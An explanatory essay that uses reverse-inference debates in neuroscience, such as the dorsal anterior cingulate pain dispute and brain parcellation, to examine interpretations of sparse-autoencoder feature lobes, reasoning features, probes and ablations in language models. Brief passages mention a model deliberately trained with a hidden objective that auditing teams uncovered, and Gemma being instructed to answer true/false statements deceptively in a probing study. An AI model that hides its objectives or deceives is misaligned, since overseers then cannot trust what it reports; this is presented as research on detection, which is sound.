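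The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC) lies on the inner surface of each hemisphere, towards the front. Researchers have variously proposed that it handles pain, conflict between responses, executive control or salience (how much something stands out). Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015), in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, attributed the disagreement to forward inference. They used Neurosynth to map where activity occurs in studies that use each of 21 words from these four theories, and found at least some activity in the dACC for every word. They then used reverse inference to find which words go with activity in the dACC, and only "pain", "painful" and "noxious" were linked to activity across most of the region.

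Lieberman and Eisenberger then examined eight points spaced along the dACC. Pain had a statistically significant association with seven of them, conflict with one, and executive control and salience with none. The highest z-score for pain was 11.98, while none of the three rival terms scored above 6.67 anywhere in the brain. "Pain" ranked first among the several hundred psychological terms in the database at six of the eight points. They concluded that pain was the best description of what the dACC does.

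Yarkoni (2015), in *Still not selective*, replied that nothing in Neurosynth supported this. A z-score measures how confident one can be that an association isn't zero, and it grows with both the amount of data and the strength of the association. (The 954 standard deviations that linked the lobes to feature directions have the same limitation.) Inferring pain from activity requires the probability of pain given the activity, which in turn requires a prior. "Pain" appears in about 3.5% of the studies in Neurosynth. With that figure as the prior, the posterior probability of pain was no higher than 10% in most of the dACC. The posterior probability for "motor", which appears in about 18% of studies, was substantially higher throughout the region.

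Neurosynth's website avoids the problem of rare and common words by giving every term a prior of 50%, and with that prior Yarkoni's figure for pain in the dACC reaches 85%. With a prior of 3.5%, which reflects how often researchers write about pain, the same evidence would give only about 17%. Lieberman and Eisenberger knew that the 50% prior was artificial and warned that their posteriors were not literal probabilities. Separately, they ran their statistical tests on z-scores because small samples are less likely to inflate z-scores than posteriors. Yarkoni accepts that 3.5% describes the world no better than 50% does, since it doesn't measure how often people feel pain. He argues that anyone who draws a reverse inference has to choose a prior and defend it.

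The comparison with "motor" is less damaging than it looks, because a process with a prior of 18% would keep a posterior of 18%, already above 10%, even if the activity were no evidence for it. The Bayes factor measures the evidence from the activity separately from the prior. A rise from 3.5% to 10% corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 3, and a rise from 50% to 85% corresponds to one of 5.7. On these numbers, activity in the dACC is weak to moderate evidence of pain, slightly stronger than Poldrack's result for Broca's area. The association is real, but much weaker than most people would take "selective" to mean.

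In their reply to Yarkoni's first criticisms, Lieberman and Eisenberger said they had meant "selective" in a weak sense, meaning that pain only had to be a more reliable source of dACC activity than the other terms they had tested. This resembles Machery's comparison between chosen hypotheses and shares its drawback, which is that the conclusion covers only the hypotheses compared.

*Pain in the ACC?* (2016), a letter by Wager, Atlas, Poldrack, Yarkoni and colleagues, reported the most direct test, which examined one of the seven points that were supposed to be selective for pain. Neurosynth contained 647 studies that reported activity within 8 mm of that point. Instead of using word counts, Wager's laboratory read the titles and abstracts of the first 240 and recorded each study's topic. Of these, 12% were about pain, half were about cognition, and 20% were about social or emotional processes.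 A later review, *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain*, gives separate figures of 19% for attention, 12% each for memory and emotion, and 8% for language.

These percentages also depend on what researchers choose to study, so they don't show how often the dACC performs each function. Wager and colleagues could also draw on recordings from individual neurons in the dACC, which show that only a small minority respond to pain, while others respond to attention, movement or the expectation of reward. Averaging activity over a region can hide these differences, and so can Neurosynth, which treats a reported drop in activity the same way as a rise.

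Lieberman and Eisenberger observed that in studies that use the term "dACC", the activity peaks just above the dACC, in an area involved in planning movement. This observation is worth keeping however the dispute is settled. Some of the earlier disagreement may therefore have been about a different brain region. If a region's boundary is inaccurate, the estimate of its selectivity will be unreliable too.

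### When the mental categories are wrong

Wager and colleagues also objected to the search for a one-word or two-word description of some 550 million neurons. A related problem is that reverse inference can only choose from a given list of mental processes, which may be wrong, and more data about brains won't correct it. Poldrack had already raised this problem in 2006. He doubted that the coarse categories BrainMap used to sort studies of cognition, such as attention, language, memory, music and reasoning, match the way the mind is organized. He called for a better cognitive ontology, meaning an agreed inventory of mental processes and the relations between them.

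In 2005, Cathy Price and Karl Friston argued that a brain region's label should explain every pattern of activity in it. Their example was a region that supposedly recognizes written words but is also active when people name pictures, name patches of colour or read braille with their fingers. They considered "recognizing word forms" too specific and proposed "sensorimotor integration" instead, because all of these tasks require people to combine perception with action. With labels like that, reverse inference would become certain, since the region would be doing the same thing whenever it was active.

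Klein illustrates the drawback of this certainty with the engine of a diesel truck. A piston normally compresses fuel and air and passes the resulting power to the wheels. When the driver engages the engine brake, the same piston uses power from the wheels to compress air, which slows the truck. We could cover both cases by saying that the piston helps to speed the truck up, slow it down or keep its speed steady, but this is true of everything under the hood. "Sensorimotor integration" likewise applies to nearly all of the cortex, so it can't explain why reading activates this patch rather than another, and it is hard to think of a theory of reading that it would rule out.

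Klein instead proposes keeping the specific functions and saying when each one applies. What a brain region is doing depends on which other regions are working with it, just as what the piston is doing depends on the valves and the ignition. Michael Anderson's theory of neural reuse, set out at length in *After Phrenology* (2014), gives a reason to expect this. It holds that evolution and learning usually put existing circuits to new uses rather than build new ones, so a single region comes to serve many tasks by working with different partners. Broca's area, for example, is also active when people prepare or imitate movements. If Anderson is right, poor selectivity reflects how the brain is organized, and better scanners will not remove it.

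One might then infer processes from whole networks of regions. Anderson suspects that the brain reuses networks too. Machery replies that this is speculation, and that networks may turn out to be much more selective than their parts. Klein wants researchers to establish which tasks share a network before they return to what each region contributes. He points out that moral decisions activate much the same regions as other tasks in which people imagine themselves in someone else's position. He infers that moral reasoning is a special case of that broader ability, with no separate pathways for different kinds of dilemma. This is itself a reverse inference, from a shared network to a shared process, so its strength depends on how selective the network is.

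Brain data can also cast doubt on the categories used to describe mental processes. Klein describes a study in which Agatha Lenartowicz and colleagues collected published results for several supposed components of cognitive control, such as working memory, response inhibition and task switching. They trained a classifier to tell the components apart by their patterns of brain activity. It distinguished most of them fairly easily, but not task switching, which Klein suggests may not be a basic mental process. The patterns for the other components overlapped considerably, so the researchers could not assign each component to its own brain region, even when the classifier could distinguish it.

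fMRI can give stronger evidence that two processes differ than that they are the same. Poldrack and Yarkoni note that fMRI is too slow to follow changes that take milliseconds, so two processes that use the same circuits in a different order could look identical.

Poldrack and Yarkoni's main example of a troublesome category is working memory. Four recent papers defined it in four different ways, including as the active maintenance of a limited amount of information and as a system that gives other processes access to the information they need. Yet more than 1,800 papers mention a "working memory task" in the title or abstract, as if everyone agreed on what such a task measures. Poldrack and Yarkoni question whether anyone could expect to find a consistent place in the brain for a concept defined so inconsistently. They helped develop the Cognitive Atlas, which records in a standard form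 the concepts psychologists use and how those concepts relate to tasks. They modelled it on the Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary for what genes and cells do.

Poldrack and Yarkoni don't expect a better vocabulary to make regions and processes line up one to one. They think it very unlikely that any single region or network corresponds neatly to working memory, just as no single gene does. That alone would not justify giving up the concept, because the only accurate replacement might be a list of separate mechanisms too long for anyone to use. They know of no general method for telling a concept that has outlived its usefulness from one that is still useful but has no counterpart in the brain.

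## Does activity in a math lobe show that the model is doing mathematics?

Li and colleagues named the math lobe for the types of document on which it most often had the highest proportion of active features. Their chart suggests that this lobe will probably dominate on a page of code or mathematics. The reverse inference, from the lobe's activity to mathematical text, also requires knowing how common mathematical text is and how often the lobe dominates on everything else. Inferring that the model is doing mathematics requires knowing which operations accompany the lobe's activity, which a chart of document types doesn't show.

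### From the lobe back to the text

Suppose the lobe is dominant in 80% of mathematical passages and 10% of all others, and that 2% of the text passing through the model is mathematical. In 10,000 passages the counts would be:

| | Mathematics | Other text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobe dominant | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Lobe not dominant | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

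Only 160 of the 1,140 passages in which the lobe is dominant, or 14%, are mathematical. The lobe's activity is still fairly good evidence of mathematics, with a Bayes factor of 8. That is well above the 2.3 that Poldrack found for Broca's area, which Li and colleagues mention as an example of the kind of specialization they were looking for. The activity makes mathematics seven times as probable, but this raises the probability only from 2% to 14%.

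If the lobe were dominant in every mathematical passage, the chance that a passage is mathematical when the lobe is dominant would rise only from 14% to 17%. Reducing the lobe's rate on other text from 10% to 1% would raise that chance to 62%. But the real lobe is also the code lobe, so code causes false alarms. If 30% of the traffic were code and the lobe were dominant in 80% of it, the chance would fall to about 5%.

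These figures depend on how much of the text is mathematical. On a homework service where half of it is, 89% of the passages in which the table's lobe is dominant would be mathematical. Waiting for three dominant passages in a row would multiply the odds by 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 only if false alarms were independent, and a spreadsheet manual that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger the next two as well.

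Even weak evidence can be a useful lead. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and challenged separate teams to find it. One team looked for features that were active when they prompted the model to show worrying behaviour, then checked these leads by reading the training documents on which the same features were active. They quickly identified the objective.

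### What is easier in a model, and what isn't

A brain scanner measures blood oxygen, with a delay of seconds and averaged over many neurons. In a language model, a researcher can record the activation of every feature on every token, and can change one word of a passage and run the model again. Selectivity for a kind of text is also easy to measure. A researcher can run the model on a million documents of their choice and count how often a lobe is dominant on each type, whereas Neurosynth's estimates depended on what neuroscientists had chosen to study.

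The operations are much harder to count, because nobody has labelled them. Every document in the Pile is labelled with its source, but nothing marks the tokens at which a model adds two numbers, carries a digit or recalls a memorized sum. Setting the model a task only partly solves this, because a model that completes "7 + 5 =" might compute the answer or retrieve it. The Bayes factor for adding depends on how often the lobe is active when the model is adding and how often it is active when the model isn't, and no one can calculate those rates without labels.

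Toneva and Wehbe (2019) gave an early warning about this problem in *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing*. They took existing recordings of the brain activity of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* one word at a time, gave the same text to four language models, and tested which brain regions each model layer could predict. If a layer predicted a region well, they used what was known about the region to interpret the layer. Citing Poldrack, they cautioned that this could become a reverse inference. They would therefore interpret a match only if earlier experiments had established what the region did in a similar task, or if the layer and a specific process explained the same part of the brain activity in the same experiment. A newly found lobe fails the first condition because no earlier experiments have established what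 it does.

### Shared subject matter without shared function

Co-activation alone does not make up for the missing labels. Features that are regularly active together may be parts of one operation, but a shared subject can produce the same pattern with no other connection between them.

Suppose that 20% of blocks are mathematical. One feature is active on Greek letters and another on the word "theorem". Each is active in half of the mathematical blocks and 2% of the others. Within each kind of block they are independent, so knowing that one is active tells you nothing about the other. In 10,000 blocks:

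| | Blocks | Each feature active | Both active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Other text | 8,000 | 160 | 3 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,160 | 503 |

If the features were unrelated overall, they would share about 135 blocks. They share 503, and phi is about 0.36. The general formula for two such features is:

φ = s(1 − s)(p − q)² / [m(1 − m)]

Here s is the share of blocks that are mathematical, p and q are the rates at which each feature is active in mathematical and other blocks, and m is its overall rate. Phi is above zero whenever p and q differ, even if the features are otherwise unrelated. Among a thousand features like these, every pair would have a phi of about 0.36, so spectral clustering would probably put them all in one lobe.

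In this example, phi is zero when calculated separately for mathematical blocks and for other blocks, which exposes the common cause. Li and colleagues pooled all the Pile's sources, but someone could repeat their analysis within each source. Any co-activation that remained would need another explanation, which could easily be a narrower subject. Within mathematics, for instance, features for triangles and angles would still activate together because some pages are about geometry.

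Features can also take part in the same operation but rarely be active together. Suppose one feature is active when a sum requires carrying a digit and another when it doesn't. Both belong to the same procedure, but they would never be active on the same token. Counting how often they appear in the same document would link them on pages full of sums, but might miss the connection in ordinary prose, where sums are rare.

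### Do "reasoning" features track reasoning?

Researchers have similarly interpreted features that are more active on worked solutions than on ordinary text as parts of the reasoning process. Ma, Liang and colleagues tested this inference in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026). In each, they picked the 100 features whose activity differed most between text containing explicit reasoning and general text from the Pile.

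Ma and colleagues then took text without reasoning and inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature. This produced a statistically significant increase in activity in 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination, though some of these increases were small. In the 14 combinations they describe in most detail, the increase was large for 23% to 66% of the features.

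Inserted words had little effect on the remaining features, so the researchers used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to test 248 of them. For each feature, it generated a hypothesis about what pattern the feature responded to and wrote two kinds of counterexample: text that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and a paraphrase of a worked solution that kept the reasoning but avoided the pattern. None of the 248 features passed this test. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "The problem asks".

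Ma and colleagues offer a possible explanation based on how SAEs are trained. The sparsity penalty shrinks every activation by a fixed amount and sets small ones to zero. Suppose a worked solution always produces one signal of size 1 for a stock phrase, together with reasoning activity of the same total size spread over 100 directions, about 0.1 in each. With λ = 0.4, the penalty shrinks each activation by up to 0.2, so the phrase's signal falls to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared size. Their theorem implies that the reasoning activity keeps at most about 5% of its squared size on average. The calculation assumes an idealized SAE and reasoning activity spread over many directions, so it shows how the problem could arise but not how often it does.

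The experiments are good evidence against the usual way of choosing reasoning features. They are weaker evidence about the model's own reasoning, because they still test whether a feature responds to reasoning in the text, and a model may read a proof without working through it. It would also help to know how many features with uncontroversial labels would pass an equally thorough search for counterexamples. Ma and colleagues point out that reasoning could be distributed over many features, so a lobe might indicate reasoning even if single features don't, though 500 features that each respond to a textbook phrase would also form a lobe.

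### Information that is present and information the model uses

A group of features may reliably carry information about the numbers in a sum without influencing the answer. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) discuss the corresponding inference in neuroscience, which they call the decoder's dictum. According to the dictum, if information can be decoded from a pattern of neural activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. They reject the dictum, arguing that decodability is a poor guide to what neural activity represents.

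Researchers can delete information from a model and measure the effect on its behaviour. Yanai Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021 with a method they called amnesic probing, which removes the information that a probe has found. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a probe's accuracy turned out to be an unreliable guide to how much the information mattered to the task.

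Tiwari and colleagues asked the same question about individual SAE features. They showed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct 1,600 true or false statements and told it to answer deceptively. A probe could read the truth signal from layer 20. They ranked the features twice, once by how closely their directions matched the probe's and once by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each feature. Only 22 features (11%) were in the top 200 of both lists, though that is nine times what chance would produce.

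Ablating 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of the model's answers, and ablating 54 changed 27%. Ablating features that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%. The probe-only features had a much larger effect on the probe's own reading. Nearly all the changes from ablating the 16 shared features were from "True" to "False", so the ablation made the model more likely to say "False" rather than more honest.

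The difference is smaller under a stricter test. When Tiwari and colleagues chose features using half the statements and ablated them on the other half, the shared features changed 12% of answers and the probe-only features 8.5%. Some of the gap comes from ranking features by direction alone, which can select features that are rarely active in this task. Ablating features chosen by both their activity and their match with the probe changed 17.6% of answers. So a probe can help locate the features a model uses, but ranking features by direction alone was a poor way to find them.

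### Input features and output features

A label based on when a feature is active may describe the model's input but not the feature's effect on its output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two separately. They first used the logit lens to find, for each feature, the 20 tokens its direction would promote most if it went straight to the model's output.

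The input score is the fraction of the feature's top-activating tokens that are among these 20. To get the output score, the researchers strongly amplify the feature while the model reads the neutral words "In my experience," and measure how much more probable the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens becomes. A feature with a high input score mainly detects certain words, and one with a high output score makes the model produce them.

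The researchers scored 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, and few had high scores on both measures. One feature from layer 8 is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model mostly wrote "school" repeatedly, as if "primary" had come just before. A feature from layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by the right amount produced "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess".

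In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and in the last third the pattern reversed. In between, both scores were low. The lobes come from layer 12 of the smaller model's 26 layers, near the end of the first half, so it is risky to guess their effects from the text that activates them. But both scores only concern particular words, so a feature that carried out an intermediate step of a calculation could score low on both.

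This distinction matters when choosing features for steering. Arad and colleagues discarded features with low output scores and tested the rest on a published benchmark. The average steering score was 0.55 at one layer and 0.47 at another, up from 0.19 and 0.14 in the original benchmark results. Their own run without the filter scored 0.29 and 0.39, so the filter accounts for only part of the improvement. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that, across several tasks and steering methods, choosing the features most correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it.

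### Why activity does not determine the effect of a change

Activity in a math lobe cannot settle whether the model is doing mathematics, because it does not show what the rest of the model does with the lobe. Li and colleagues recorded the features at layer 12 while the model read existing documents, so the later layers had no effect on the recordings. If someone replaced all the later layers with random numbers, every count, phi coefficient and lobe would stay the same, but removing the math lobe would have completely different consequences.

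Many methods of choosing features also look at the model's output, so this argument doesn't cover them. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a more general result that does. In one of their examples, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that a statistical method ranked most important for such questions raised this to 0.353, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing their overall results, to illustrate the mismatch between rank and effect, not to show how common it is.

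The quantity they want to know is the effect of a specific edit on a specific output. Let H be the model's activity, F(H) the log-probability of the correct answer and Δ(H) the edit. The gradient ∇F(H) gives the rate at which F changes as each number in H changes. For a small edit, the average effect over many prompts is approximately:

α = average of Δ(H) · ∇F(H)

Researchers call this kind of estimate attribution patching, and it takes one backward pass through the model for each prompt. Guo and colleagues ask whether α can be worked out from activity and outputs on ordinary, unedited text. Correlations, differences between group averages and probe weights are computed from these data alone.

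In general, activity alone can't show how a model computes its output. Suppose that two numbers inside a model, x₁ and x₂, are always equal on ordinary text, and that the output always equals them too. The model might be computing its output as x₁, as x₂, or as 100x₁ − 99x₂, and all three formulas fit every observation. But if an experimenter adds 1 to x₁ without changing x₂, the output rises by 1 under the first formula, doesn't change under the second, and rises by 100 under the third.

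The proof generalizes this. Ordinary text moves the activity in some directions and not in others. If a direction v is at right angles to every difference between observed activity vectors, we can add the term t v · (H − H₁) to F, where H₁ is one of those vectors and t is any number. This term is zero on all the observed text, so every score based on that text stays the same. But an edit of size ε along v now has an extra effect of εt. Since t is arbitrary, the observations do not determine even the sign of the edit's effect.

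This result holds only if the average edit has some component in a direction in which activity on ordinary text never varies, and if the added term is one that the model could plausibly contain. Guo and colleagues analyzed prompts in groups with the same task, answer and length. No group had more than 11 prompts, so activity within a group could vary in at most ten directions out of thousands. It is unsurprising, then, that more than 99.9% of a typical steering edit lay outside them. A larger and more varied sample would cover far more directions, and the proof might then no longer apply. The proof also doesn't limit someone who has the model itself, because they can calculate the gradient.

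### Why probes and gradients disagree

A linear probe can mislead even when the text covers every direction. To predict the effect of an edit from a probe, one fits a straight line relating the feature's activity to the output across many prompts, then multiplies the slope by the average size of the edit. Calling this prediction ρ, Guo and colleagues show that its difference from α always splits into three terms:

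ρ − α = s + c − e

For each term, the table gives an example from their proof. In each row the other two terms are zero, and the last column shows the average change in the output from making the whole edit.

| Term | Ordinary text | Edit | Probe (ρ) | Gradient (α) | Whole edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s, Stein residual | x is −1 or 1, output is x³ | Add 1 to x | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| c, omitted variable | x₁ always equals x₂, output is x₂ | Add 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
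| e, edit–gradient covariance | x is 0 or 2, output is x²/4 | Set x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The Stein residual arises because the probe fits a straight line across the observed points, while the gradient measures the curve's slope at those points. The omitted-variable term arises when something else varies with the feature on ordinary text but stays fixed during the edit. This is the common-cause problem again, since a "theorem" feature may predict correct answers because it accompanies the features that produce them. The last term arises in ablation, where the size of the edit depends on how active the feature is, and the model may be most sensitive to the feature when the feature is most active.

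In the last row, the probe's prediction for the whole ablation is exactly right, and the gradient's is wrong by a factor of two. The equation explains why the two predictions differ, but experiments are needed to show which is closer to the truth for a large edit.

### How well the predictions worked

Guo and colleagues tested both predictions on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, with one SAE for each. Their SAE for Gemma-2-2B has the same layer, number of features and average number of active features per token as the SAE used to find the lobes. The eleven tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms, addition and two-digit subtraction.

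In one experiment they steered the features with the largest probe slopes by a small amount. The probes overestimated the effect, typically by a factor of 130 to 400 depending on the model. The gradients were almost exactly right and had the correct sign in all 380 cases, which is partly to be expected because a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small change. At a step as large as the feature's highest observed activation, the gradients still had the right sign in at least 93% of cases. At five times that size, most gradient predictions for one of the two sets of features tested were wrong by more than half. The Golden Gate Bridge experiment held its feature at ten times its maximum activation, so a gradient might have predicted the effect poorly.

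Ablation is a more independent check. The researchers set one feature at a time to zero at every token except the first and compared the change in the answer's log-probability with the predictions from gradients and probes. Among ablations that had any effect, gradients predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and probes did so in 17% to 35%.

The probes scored below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing largely because they read each feature only at the last token of the prompt. If a feature was active earlier but not there, the probe predicted no change, which Guo and colleagues counted as wrong. The low score therefore doesn't mean that the probes usually predicted the wrong direction. Probes that averaged over all the tokens rarely had this problem, but they still disagreed with the gradient about the direction of the effect in 16%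 to 54% of cases. Small samples make the estimated direction unreliable, but in the steering analysis, the probe's slope and the gradient estimate had opposite signs for 27 of the 141 pairs of features and tasks where both were clearly different from zero.

Gradients predicted the direction of an ablation's effect better than its size. Within a task, the correlation between predicted and actual changes averaged about 0.6 for the two Gemma models and more than 0.9 for GPT-2 and Llama.

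Finally, Guo and colleagues used several methods to choose sets of up to ten features and ablated them on new prompts. Sets chosen by gradients had larger effects than those chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations of model and task. Their advantage over sets chosen by the statistical method from the Turkish example was less certain, and on Gemma-2-2B the statistical method did better on average. Scores based on ordinary activity can evidently find influential features some of the time.

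The experiments cover one layer of each model, mostly single features and small sets, and tasks with a known correct answer. Removing a math lobe with thousands of features would be a much larger edit than any tested, and the errors in a gradient estimate could grow with the size of the edit. Guo and colleagues also leave open whether a feature is the mechanism behind a behaviour. Their method could estimate how much removing the math lobe would lower the probability of "12" after "7 + 5 =", but it could not show whether the lobe did the addition itself.

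## Are the boundaries in the model or in the method?

The math lobe's false alarm rate and the damage from removing it both depend on which features it contains. A clustering algorithm assigned features to lobes using settings that Li and colleagues chose, and other settings would have put some features in a different lobe. Neuroscientists face the same problem when they divide up the cortex, and they have studied for longer how much their maps depend on the method.

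### Clusters in data without groups

K-means, the last step in making the lobes, returns however many groups the user asks for. If 1,000 people have ages spread evenly from 0 to 80, k-means divides them at about 40 when asked for two groups, and at about 20, 40 and 60 when asked for four. There is no gap in the ages at 40, so the two-way division groups a 39-year-old with toddlers rather than with a 41-year-old. Yet it still accounts for 75% of the variance in age, and anyone could name the two groups "young" and "old".

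This division is also highly repeatable. In a second sample of 1,000 people, the cut would usually fall within about a year of the first, and about 99% of people would get the same label from either sample. But the algorithm would give consistent answers for the same kind of data with or without a natural border, so this repeatability is not evidence of one.

Agreement between two different measurements is better evidence, but it can also occur without a real boundary. Dividing people by age or by how grey their hair is would produce much the same groups, because hair tends to go grey with age. The lobes could match the directions of their features for a similar reason. If features varied smoothly from the most technical to the most conversational, in both when they are active and where they point, the two clusterings would each split the range somewhere near the middle and agree far more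 than expected by chance. The agreement of 954 standard deviations rules out unrelated clusterings, but it doesn't show a gap between the lobes.

Von Luxburg's tutorial describes one way to look for a gap, using the eigenvalues that the method computes along with the eigenvectors. If the data contain four well-separated groups, the first four eigenvalues are close to zero and the fifth is much larger. If the groups blur into one another, there may be no clear jump, and so no reason in the data to prefer a particular number of groups. Li and colleagues show divisions into two and three lobes without arguing that either number is correct. They also note that a brain can be studied at different scales, as single neurons, groups of neurons or groups of groups, and that it isn't obvious in advance which will be most useful.

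### What happened when neuroscientists divided the cortex

In *The organization of the human cerebral cortex estimated by intrinsic functional connectivity*, Yeo and colleagues (2011) used scans of 1,000 people at rest to group places in the cortex whose activity rises and falls together, much as Li and colleagues grouped features. They published one map with 7 networks and another with 17. They replicated both, so replication could not show which number was right.

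In association cortex, the regions that are neither mainly sensory nor mainly motor, the pattern of connections often changed abruptly from one network to the next. Within sensory and motor cortex, it changed gradually across neighbouring areas, following the layout of the body or the visual field. A border drawn through this gradual change resembles the cut at age 40.

In 2016 Matthew Glasser and colleagues used data from 210 adults to divide each hemisphere of the cortex into 180 areas, looking for borders where several measurements change together. They measured the structure of the cortex, its activity during tasks, its connections and the layout of its sensory maps. Earlier researchers had already described 83 of the areas, from post-mortem tissue or by other specialized methods. This overlap is the best evidence that the algorithm does not create all such borders, because a quirk of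 one method is unlikely to reappear in the tissue. The evidence is strongest where two measurements both change sharply at the same place, since a shared gradient would not produce that.

A border that is real on average may still be in the wrong place for a particular person. *Functional localization of visual motion area FST in humans* compared Glasser's map with areas that researchers had located in individuals by measuring brain responses to moving images. The median overlap was 43% for one area and 11% for another. Small shifts greatly reduce the overlap of small areas (a square 10 mm wide that is 5 mm out of place scores only 50%), but anyone using the map to measure activity in the second area would mostly be measuring its neighbours. A map can also leave out borders. According to *Graph Theory Measures and Their Application to Neurosurgical Eloquence*, many atlases show the anterior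 cingulate cortex as one region, although its structure and connections vary enough to justify dividing it. The dispute about pain concerned part of this region.

Mapping each person separately seemed like a solution. Laumann, Gordon and colleagues (2015), in *Functional System and Areal Organization of a Highly Sampled Individual Human Brain*, found that one person's map was reproducible and agreed with the person's activity during tasks. The map required a great deal of data and had features that the group map lacked.

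Salehi and colleagues (2020), in *There is no single functional atlas even for a single individual*, reported that the borders within one person's brain move when the task changes. According to *Structure–function relationships across scales*, they move reliably enough that a map can be used to predict which task the person was doing. The same review mentions the objection that a small change in one region during a task could reshape the map on a large scale, so a border may move although the tissue on either side of it has not changed.

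*Individual connectivity-based parcellations reflect functional properties of human auditory cortex* gives some idea of how much a task shifts the borders in auditory cortex. A person's map during a task overlapped more with the same person's map at rest than with other people's maps during tasks. Two resting maps of the same person usually overlapped even more. So the task did shift the borders, but by less than they varied between people.

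In their 2018 review of imaging-based brain maps, Simon Eickhoff, Thomas Yeo and Sarah Genon argued that the brain has several kinds of spatial organization at different scales. If so, two maps based on different measurements can disagree without either being wrong. Researchers can examine which measurements change at a border, how sharply they change, and in which people.

### Six choices behind the lobes

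Li and colleagues had to choose the number of groups before dividing the features. The code-and-math lobe appears when they ask for two or three groups, but the dialogue lobe appears only when they ask for three. A larger number might have separated mathematics from programming. They also say that the lobes match the directions of the features only "at coarse enough scale", so the match may not extend to finer divisions.

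The code-and-math lobe also appeared under all five **affinity scores**, while the other borders shifted between scores. Li and colleagues then used phi, the score whose lobes best matched the directions, to report how far the match exceeded chance. Picking the best of five scores makes a strong result more likely, but it could not by itself produce one so far from chance.

The 256-token **window** determines what kind of relationship is measured. On a page of sums, features for digits and for equals signs look closely related with this window, but they would be mutually exclusive with a window of one token. Long windows also hide differences between common features. A feature active on a random 1% of tokens appears in 92% of 256-token windows, and one active on 2% appears in 99%.

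An activation had to exceed a threshold of 1 to count. Some features usually activate more strongly than others, so a single threshold excludes more of the weaker features' activity. The threshold also affects how broad each feature's subject seems. Cammarata describes a neuron that activates strongly for the Titanic and more weakly for subjects such as other voyages and steam engines. A lower threshold would add many links between loosely related subjects, which could move features from one lobe to another.

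Changing the corpus can change the links between features even when the model stays the same. The "theorem" and Greek-letter features, for example, were each active in half of all mathematical blocks and 2% of the others. When a fifth of the blocks were mathematical, their phi was 0.36. It would be 0.16 if only 2% were mathematical, and zero in a corpus of pure mathematics. Changing the corpus is the closest equivalent to giving a person in a scanner a different task, but a model has no resting state to use as a standard.

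Finally, Li and colleagues named lobes at only one layer. They found that the directions of the features are concentrated in fewer dimensions in the middle of the model than near either end. The variance of the cloud of features falls off as a power law, with a slope of −0.47 at layer 12 but only −0.24 at layer 0 and −0.25 at layer 24. Lobes at other layers could easily have different borders. It isn't clear what it would mean for the math lobe to continue at layer 13, because that layer has its own SAE with its own features.

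The code-and-math lobe is considerably more credible than the dialogue lobe because it still appears when the score and the number of groups change. Li and colleagues derived all their lobes from one window, one threshold and one corpus, so the effect of those choices is unknown.

### Different dictionaries from the same model

So far the list of features has stayed fixed, but an SAE's designers choose how many features it has. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) found that this choice changes what the features are. The paper compared eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma-2-2b.

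They mainly added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the change in the smaller one's error when rebuilding the model's activity. The error fell if a feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and rose if the feature duplicated something already there. They found many features of both kinds, so a small dictionary is incomplete, and a large one partly describes the same information in finer pieces. They cite earlier work in which a small SAE had features for mathematical text in general and a larger one had features for particular kinds of mathematics.

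Larger dictionaries can also merge features. For example, a small SAE might represent coloured shapes with three features for colours and three for shapes, so that a blue square activates two of them. A large SAE can have nine features, one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only one, which lowers the sparsity penalty. Leask and colleagues trained further SAEs on the feature directions to decompose such combinations. A feature for Einstein split into components that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

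Combining and splitting features could both alter lobes. A feature that combines algebra with French must go into either a mathematical lobe or a French one, whereas separate algebra and French features could each go into their own lobe. Splitting affects the labels, because Li and colleagues named each lobe by the proportion of its features that was active. If 20 of a lobe's 100 features are active in a block, the proportion is 20%. If a larger SAE splits every feature into four, only one of which is active at a time, the proportion falls to 20 out of 400, or 5%. A lobe whose features had not split could then rank above it. Leask and colleagues call the choice of dictionary size subjective and recommend trying several sizes.

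Even with the size fixed, an SAE's features depend on the random numbers from which training starts. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares pairs of SAEs that differ only in this random seed. It counts a feature as shared if it has a close counterpart in the other SAE. SAEs trained on a small model, Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

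Features with a readable theme did not always reappear in the second SAE. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, but its best match there was an unrelated feature for characters inside longer words.

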